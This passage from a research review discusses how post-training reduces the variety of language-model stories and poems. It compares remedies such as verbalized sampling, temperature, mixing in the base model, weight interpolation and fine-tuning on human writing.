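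Zhang and colleagues report that verbalized sampling after DPO retains 66.8 percent of the base model's diversity, compared with 23.8 percent for single requests. This recovers about 57 percent of the diversity that post-training removed. Even this figure may overstate the recovery, because the chat model wrote its poems in a list and could make each one differ from the others, while the base model could not. The test also covers only poems from one model lineage, so SFT and DPO might affect stories differently.

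### Plot, wording and voice

Some of the recovered stories printed as examples differ in more than names and scenery. One prompt asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye". In all three examples from single requests, a woman called Elara vanishes, leaving her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, one story has a friend email that he is moving to Patagonia, in another the last star in the universe goes out, and in a third a DJ collapses in the middle of a song. Zhang and colleagues chose these examples and may have picked striking ones.

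The voice changes less than the plot. All three varied stories describe the ending by what it was not. The friend's message contains no apology, the star does not explode and the music does not fade out. For another prompt, "He was still in the building", single requests produced stories about detectives searching for suspects, two of whom realize "He wasn't alone." Verbalized sampling replaced the detectives with a scientist guarding a dangerous experiment, an old man wandering through his memories and a man working late in a library, who also realizes that he wasn't alone.

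Human ratings support a modest increase in plot variety from verbalized sampling. Thirty annotators rated how much the plots differed in pairs of stories by DeepSeek-R1, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Pairs from single requests averaged 2.74, those from a plain list 2.76 and those from verbalized sampling 3.06. Asking for probabilities seems to have mattered here, since the plain list scored almost the same as single requests. But the comparison used only 30 pairs per method, on ten topics.

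These ratings also show that embedding distance can overstate differences in plot. In the automatic test, the plain list raised the diversity of DeepSeek-R1's stories from 24.8 to 41.8 percent, a larger gain than most models made with any method. The two tests used different prompts, but the contrast suggests that some of the added distance came from changes that readers didn't regard as a different plot.

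Wording changed little too. Zhang and colleagues measured it with ROUGE-L, which scores how many words two texts share in the same order. Averaged over the nine models, the overlap between stories fell only from 18.7 to 17.4 percent. Even unrelated English stories share many common words, so the score may have had little room to fall. Zhang and colleagues did not ask the annotators to judge narrative voice in the stories, and the human test for style covered only poems. The poems' rating rose from 1.90 to 2.39, still closer to "somewhat similar" than to "somewhat dissimilar".

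### Describing a range without drawing from it

Changing the sampling settings has recovered less variety than changing the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.4 to 1.4 in two models, verbalized sampling balanced diversity and quality better than single requests. The two methods can be combined, because temperature affects each token while verbalized sampling affects which story the model writes.

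Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, show why temperature may be too weak. In 200 separate calls, they asked GPT-4o to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, and it answered A every time. On some such tasks, the log-probabilities of the two leading options differed by more than 14. Temperature divides that difference, and a 70 to 30 split requires a difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The temperature would therefore have to be around 17, far above OpenAI's maximum of 2.

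GPT-4o closely reproduced simple distributions when asked to describe them in a single reply. Jang and colleagues tested it on five such distributions, comparing eight prompts that asked for one answer per call with two that asked for a description. They scored each prompt by total variation distance, the amount of probability that would have to move to turn the model's distribution into the correct one. The one-answer prompts averaged between 0.43 and 0.52, even with instructions to reason step by step. Both description prompts scored 0.03. One asked for a list of examples and the other for probabilities, so here too a list was enough to recover the distribution.

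The task is easier for the describing model, because the prompt states the distribution and the model only has to repeat it. In a harder second test, GPT-4o had to estimate how the public had answered 100 questions from American opinion surveys, without being told the results. Its descriptions were 0.22 away from the real results, while answers collected by having it play 100 different people were 0.46 away. For 57 percent of the person-question pairs, it gave the same answer in all 50 repeated calls.

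The gap between what a model can describe and what it produces one answer at a time also widens through post-training. In OLMo 2, the average distance from the requested distribution rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR, with almost equal increases at SFT and DPO. The base model was already an unreliable source of random answers, and post-training made it worse.

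Jang and colleagues did not test stories, and choosing between A and B requires no invention. Still, a writer could apply the same idea to stories by having the model list possible premises, drawing one with a random number generator, and having the model write it. Mozo Quesada and colleagues did something similar with character names and removed most of the repetition. The approach would help less with habits that recur in the writing itself, such as ending stories calmly.

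### The claim that prompting cannot repair the loss

Karouzos and colleagues seem to contradict these results. They conclude that the collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning when a finished model is being used rather than trained. They suppressed the reasoning of Olmo 3's Think models by supplying an empty reasoning section, and the final answers remained almost as alike as before.

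Stories were a partial exception. Without reasoning, the mean embedding distance between them rose by 0.046, about 14 percent of what training had removed. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that reasoning imposes narrative templates.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw, because they never asked the models for several answers at once. With or without reasoning, each model wrote one story per request, in 16 independent runs. Switching off the reasoning therefore does little to increase variety across answers generated separately. The same weights might still produce a more varied set when asked for a list, as the models in Zhang and colleagues' experiments did.

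Verbalized sampling might work less well on the Think models, however, because they have only 7 billion parameters and smaller models gained less from it. They also lost most of their variety at SFT, and the variety Tulu 3 lost at that stage was the part that verbalized sampling did not restore. Running the same prompts on Olmo 3's released checkpoints would show whether the method generally fails to restore variety lost at SFT or whether this is specific to Tulu 3's lineage.

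### Mixing in the base model

Peeperkorn and colleagues try to restore variety with conformative decoding, which consults the base model at every token. They score each candidate token x by

γ ln p_chat(x) + (1 − γ) ln p_base(x)

and sample from the rescaled scores. With γ at 0.5, the value they used, the two models count equally. If the chat model gives the name Elias a probability of 90 percent and Tom 10 percent, while the base model gives each 50 percent, the mixture gives Elias 75 percent and Tom 25. The paper says that a higher γ would increase diversity, but γ is the weight of the chat model in this formula, so a lower one should.

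The base model can influence the choice only among tokens that are already probable under the chat model. Before mixing, Peeperkorn and colleagues keep only the chat model's most probable tokens, enough to cover 95 percent of its probability. If the chat model gave Elias 96 percent, every other name would be discarded and the base model would have no influence. Mixing first gave more variety in early trials but often produced poor text.

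Peeperkorn and colleagues tested the method on the same 53 writing prompts and five finished models as in their earlier comparisons. In four models, answers to the same prompt became more varied on all three per-prompt measures. Llama 3.1 8B improved on none of them, and its wording became less varied. MAUVE and recall, which pool all the prompts, improved in every model. Precision held steady or rose slightly, so the stories resembled human ones at least as closely as before. They call the gains modest and suggest that the method did little for Llama because its stories had lost the least variety.

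The method first discards tokens that the chat model is unlikely to produce, so its success is partial evidence that the chat model had kept some variety. Every word in the more varied stories was one that the chat model might have written at that point. But the base model changed the odds at each step, and hundreds of small changes can add up to a story that the chat model would almost never write alone. The method also requires running two models at once and having the weights of both, which rules out most commercial assistants.

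Jang and colleagues also mixed the two models by adding varying amounts of the difference between their weights to the base model. Qwen2.5's distance from the requested distributions rose from 0.20 with none of the difference to 0.46 with all of it, and to 0.52 with 1.25 times the difference, which goes further than the released model. OLMo 2's SFT update had a similar but smaller effect. The prompt stayed the same, so the change in weights caused the increase. The narrowing therefore grows with the size of the update, and a developer who keeps the base model can undo some of the narrowing without new training data.

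Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, tested whether a base model can already give a chat model's answers. If so, post-training mostly selects among answers the base model could already give. They used models with 7 billion parameters, 434 controversial questions and 50 open-ended ones. The prompt showed the base model example questions with the chat model's answers, along with a summary of the answer it was supposed to match.

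For each question, Lake and colleagues took the closest of the base model's five attempts and measured the share of word stems it had in common with the chat model's answer. For Llama 2, the share was 0.33 on the open-ended questions and 0.31 on the controversial ones, compared with averages of 0.34 and 0.36 between two of the chat model's own answers. The test is generous because it compares a best attempt with an average, and because the summary reveals much of the content. The results support the idea that post-training selects from what the base model can do, but they don't show that the chat model retains the answers it no longer gives.

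Lake and colleagues also argue that little of value disappears. Content that appeared only in the base model's answers was usually unhelpful. The chat model's answers were much longer and often covered both sides of a question, whereas the base model's tended to take one. A single chat model answer therefore included information that had been spread over several base model answers. This argument is weaker for fiction, because one story can't easily follow five unrelated plots. A list of five stories has room for all of them, which may partly explain why lists recover so much variety.

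### Further training

New training can widen a model's range whether the old variety was lost or only suppressed. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small chat models on human answers to three large surveys. They divided how often two of a model's answers matched by how often two people's answers matched, so a ratio of 2 means the model's answers matched twice as often. Three of the four models began with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough examples, all four came close to 1 on every survey.

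The same training can also reduce variety. The researchers measured how similar solutions to programming problems were. Before SFT, some models were less varied than the human programmers and others were more varied, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. SFT moved the ratios toward 1 from both directions, as one would expect from the form of its loss.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on the remaining error. If C is the average similarity between two answers to the same prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

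|C_human − C_model| ≤ √KL

where KL is the divergence of the model from the human distribution. A divergence of 0.01 guarantees that the two similarities differ by at most 0.1. For stories, however, the divergence adds up over every token. At only 0.01 per token, a story of 500 tokens has a divergence of 5, whose square root is more than 2. Two numbers between 0 and 1 can never differ by that much, so the guarantee says nothing about fiction of ordinary length. SFT on human stories may still restore variety, but the theorem does not promise it, and the experiments included no stories.

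Further training has a clearer effect on voice. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, 28 trained writers and three language models imitated 50 acclaimed authors in excerpts of 200 to 450 words. Experts preferred the human excerpts until the models were trained on an author's complete works, after which the experts chose the AI excerpt 62 percent of the time. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* attributes the reversal to the loss of recognizable machine habits, such as frequent clichés. After fine-tuning, the MFA-trained readers also found the AI excerpts more faithful to the author's style, with an odds ratio of about 8.

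Prompting alone had not produced these voices convincingly, although the pre-training data probably included many of the authors' books. That suggests post-training suppresses voice more deeply than plot, or that pre-training never taught the models to imitate a single author so closely. Prompting base models in the same way could help distinguish between these explanations.

Fifty models, each tuned on a different author, would presumably write in more varied voices than one assistant. But each model's texts could still be much alike, and the judges compared excerpts for quality and style, not for how much one model's texts differed. The writing prompts also specified what each excerpt should contain, so the study didn't test whether the tuned models could invent varied plots.
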